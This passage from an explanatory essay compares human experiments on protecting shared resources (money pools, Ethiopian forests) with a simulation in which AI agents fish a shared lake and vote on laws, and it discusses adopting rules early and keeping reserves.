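Human groups can also be slower to protect a small resource than a large one. Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017), in *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?*, studied 258 people in groups of three that shared a pool of either $20 or $100, which did not regrow. In each of up to five periods, every member could claim any amount of what remained. If the group left enough, a fifth of the original pool then moved to a safe account, where it earned 50% interest for the three members to share equally.

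A dollar left in the pool was therefore worth 50 cents to each member, or $1.50 to the group, while a dollar claimed was worth $1 to whoever claimed it. A selfish player would try to claim everything at once. If nobody claimed anything, the group's money would grow by 50%.

Some groups could also vote before each period on how much of the pool to make unavailable. The middle of the three votes was binding.

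| | $20 pool | $100 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average share each member requested in period 1, no vote | 37% | 68% |
| Average share each member requested in period 1, with vote | 18% | 9% |
| Growth of the group's money, no vote | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Growth of the group's money, with vote | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Votes for complete protection | 58% | 83% |
| Votes for no protection | 23% | 7% |

The option to vote multiplied growth by 26.8 in the rich groups and by 4.4 in the poor ones. The first ratio is so large mostly because rich groups without a vote had almost no growth. The gains were 38.7 and 24.6 percentage points, so voting helped poor groups a great deal too.

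The remaining difference arose largely because fewer poor groups adopted protection. In the first period, 56% of the poor groups protected the whole pool, compared with 80% of the rich groups. Protection worked equally well for both, because nobody could touch protected money.

When poor groups voted to leave money unprotected, their members took 65% of it in the first period, whereas members of poor groups that had no vote requested 37%. Leibbrandt and Lynham suggest that the vote may have weakened people's sense that they ought to hold back. Another possibility is selection, since groups that voted against protection probably contained more people who wanted to take the money.

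Puzon and Willinger report a similar pattern in *Can Common Ownership Prevent the Tragedy of the Commons?* Voting led to more frequent and stronger protection than the other institutions they tested, and their results were clearer when the resource was booming than when it was in decline.

These experiments resemble the plentiful lake more than the fatal one. A $20 pool is small, but nobody had to live on it, and complete protection was the best outcome for every group, rich or poor. People may have voted carelessly because they had little to lose. On the fatal lake, agents rejected laws under which some of them would have lost everything.

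### Elections and norms in Ethiopian forests

Gatiso and colleagues, whose participants in Ethiopia cooperated less when trees were scarce, also compared ways of governing the forest. Elections increased cooperation whether trees were scarce or abundant. Sanctions imposed by the researchers weakened people's own willingness to cooperate when trees were abundant, but not when they were scarce. Even under scarcity, elections were far more effective than sanctions. This is the most direct evidence from humans that a good institution can keep working when supply is short.

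People can also face scarcity when they lose other income. In *When Needs Change Norms*, Suri, Börner and colleagues (2026) put 162 Ethiopian farmers into groups of three, and each group managed a simulated forest of 100 trees. The forest regrew by 10% each round, so a group could safely cut nine trees per round. At first the farmers had another income that covered their living costs. After five rounds, the researchers restored the forest and took this income away.

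Half of the groups first heard a recording of local people discussing sustainable forestry, and their members then said how many trees each person should cut at most. The table shows the average number of trees each group cut per round, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| | With other income | Without other income |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of the norm | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Reminder of the norm | 7.1 | 9.1 |

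Both types of group cut about two more trees after losing the income, even though the loss did not change the reward for cutting another tree. The farmers who had heard the recording raised the limit they named from an average of 2.64 trees each to 3.54, above the three trees each that the forest could replace. They did not become much more likely to exceed their limit. The poorer rounds always came second, so practice or fatigue may also have contributed.

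The reminder reduced the harvest by roughly 2.5 trees both before and after the loss of income. Suri and colleagues conclude that it did not lead to more cooperation after the loss, but that is too pessimistic, because their test measured whether the reminder helped more after the loss than before it. The norm became looser but still kept the groups' harvest close to what the forest could replace.

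A loosened norm would do more damage on a lake like Rehm's, which has no margin for overuse. The farmers' scarcity was also manageable, because they could have kept their forest full indefinitely by cutting nine trees a round.

### When rules come too late, and when limits cannot suffice

On the middle lake, a law that made agents set aside their early surplus could have saved everyone. The groups with laws failed there because they did not adopt adequate rules in time.

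Passing a law early was also associated with success on the fatal lake. Across the three versions with voting, 20 of the 66 groups that passed their first law in the first round succeeded, as did 4 of the 24 that passed it in the second or third round. None of the 30 groups that waited longer or never passed a law succeeded. The link may exist only because some groups are better at both fishing and passing laws. Still, groups have a good reason to hurry, because the surplus that could carry them through later rounds exists only at the start.

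The best way to keep rules from coming too late is probably to agree on them while the resource is still healthy, as the farmers around Valencia did with their drought procedures. A group of agents could adopt catch limits and savings rules that tighten automatically as capacity falls. The threshold must be high enough to leave time for recovery, and the replayed law's threshold of 10 fish was too low. The simulation could test each proposal against a future shortage as well as the current state of the lake. This would have revealed the mistake in Mistral Small 4's payment law before anyone needed the money.

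Elections and extended reasoning may help groups adopt better rules, but neither increases the supply of fish. On the fatal lake, even a group that passed perfect catch limits in the first round would eventually have too little for five agents. It needs a reserve, outside help or a lower need per member. Rehm's treasury is the best evidence for this approach, although most models failed to use it. Once the lake has shrunk, a standing rule could automatically give each agent the 1.4 fish it lacks per round, so the group would not need to write and pass a law during a crisis. Rehm did not test such a rule.

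If there is no reserve, the group has to decide who goes without, and some ways of deciding are fairer than others. Agents proposed one law that removed members by their position in a list and another that removed the newest members first. A real lottery would have been easy to write, since the simulation let laws use random numbers.
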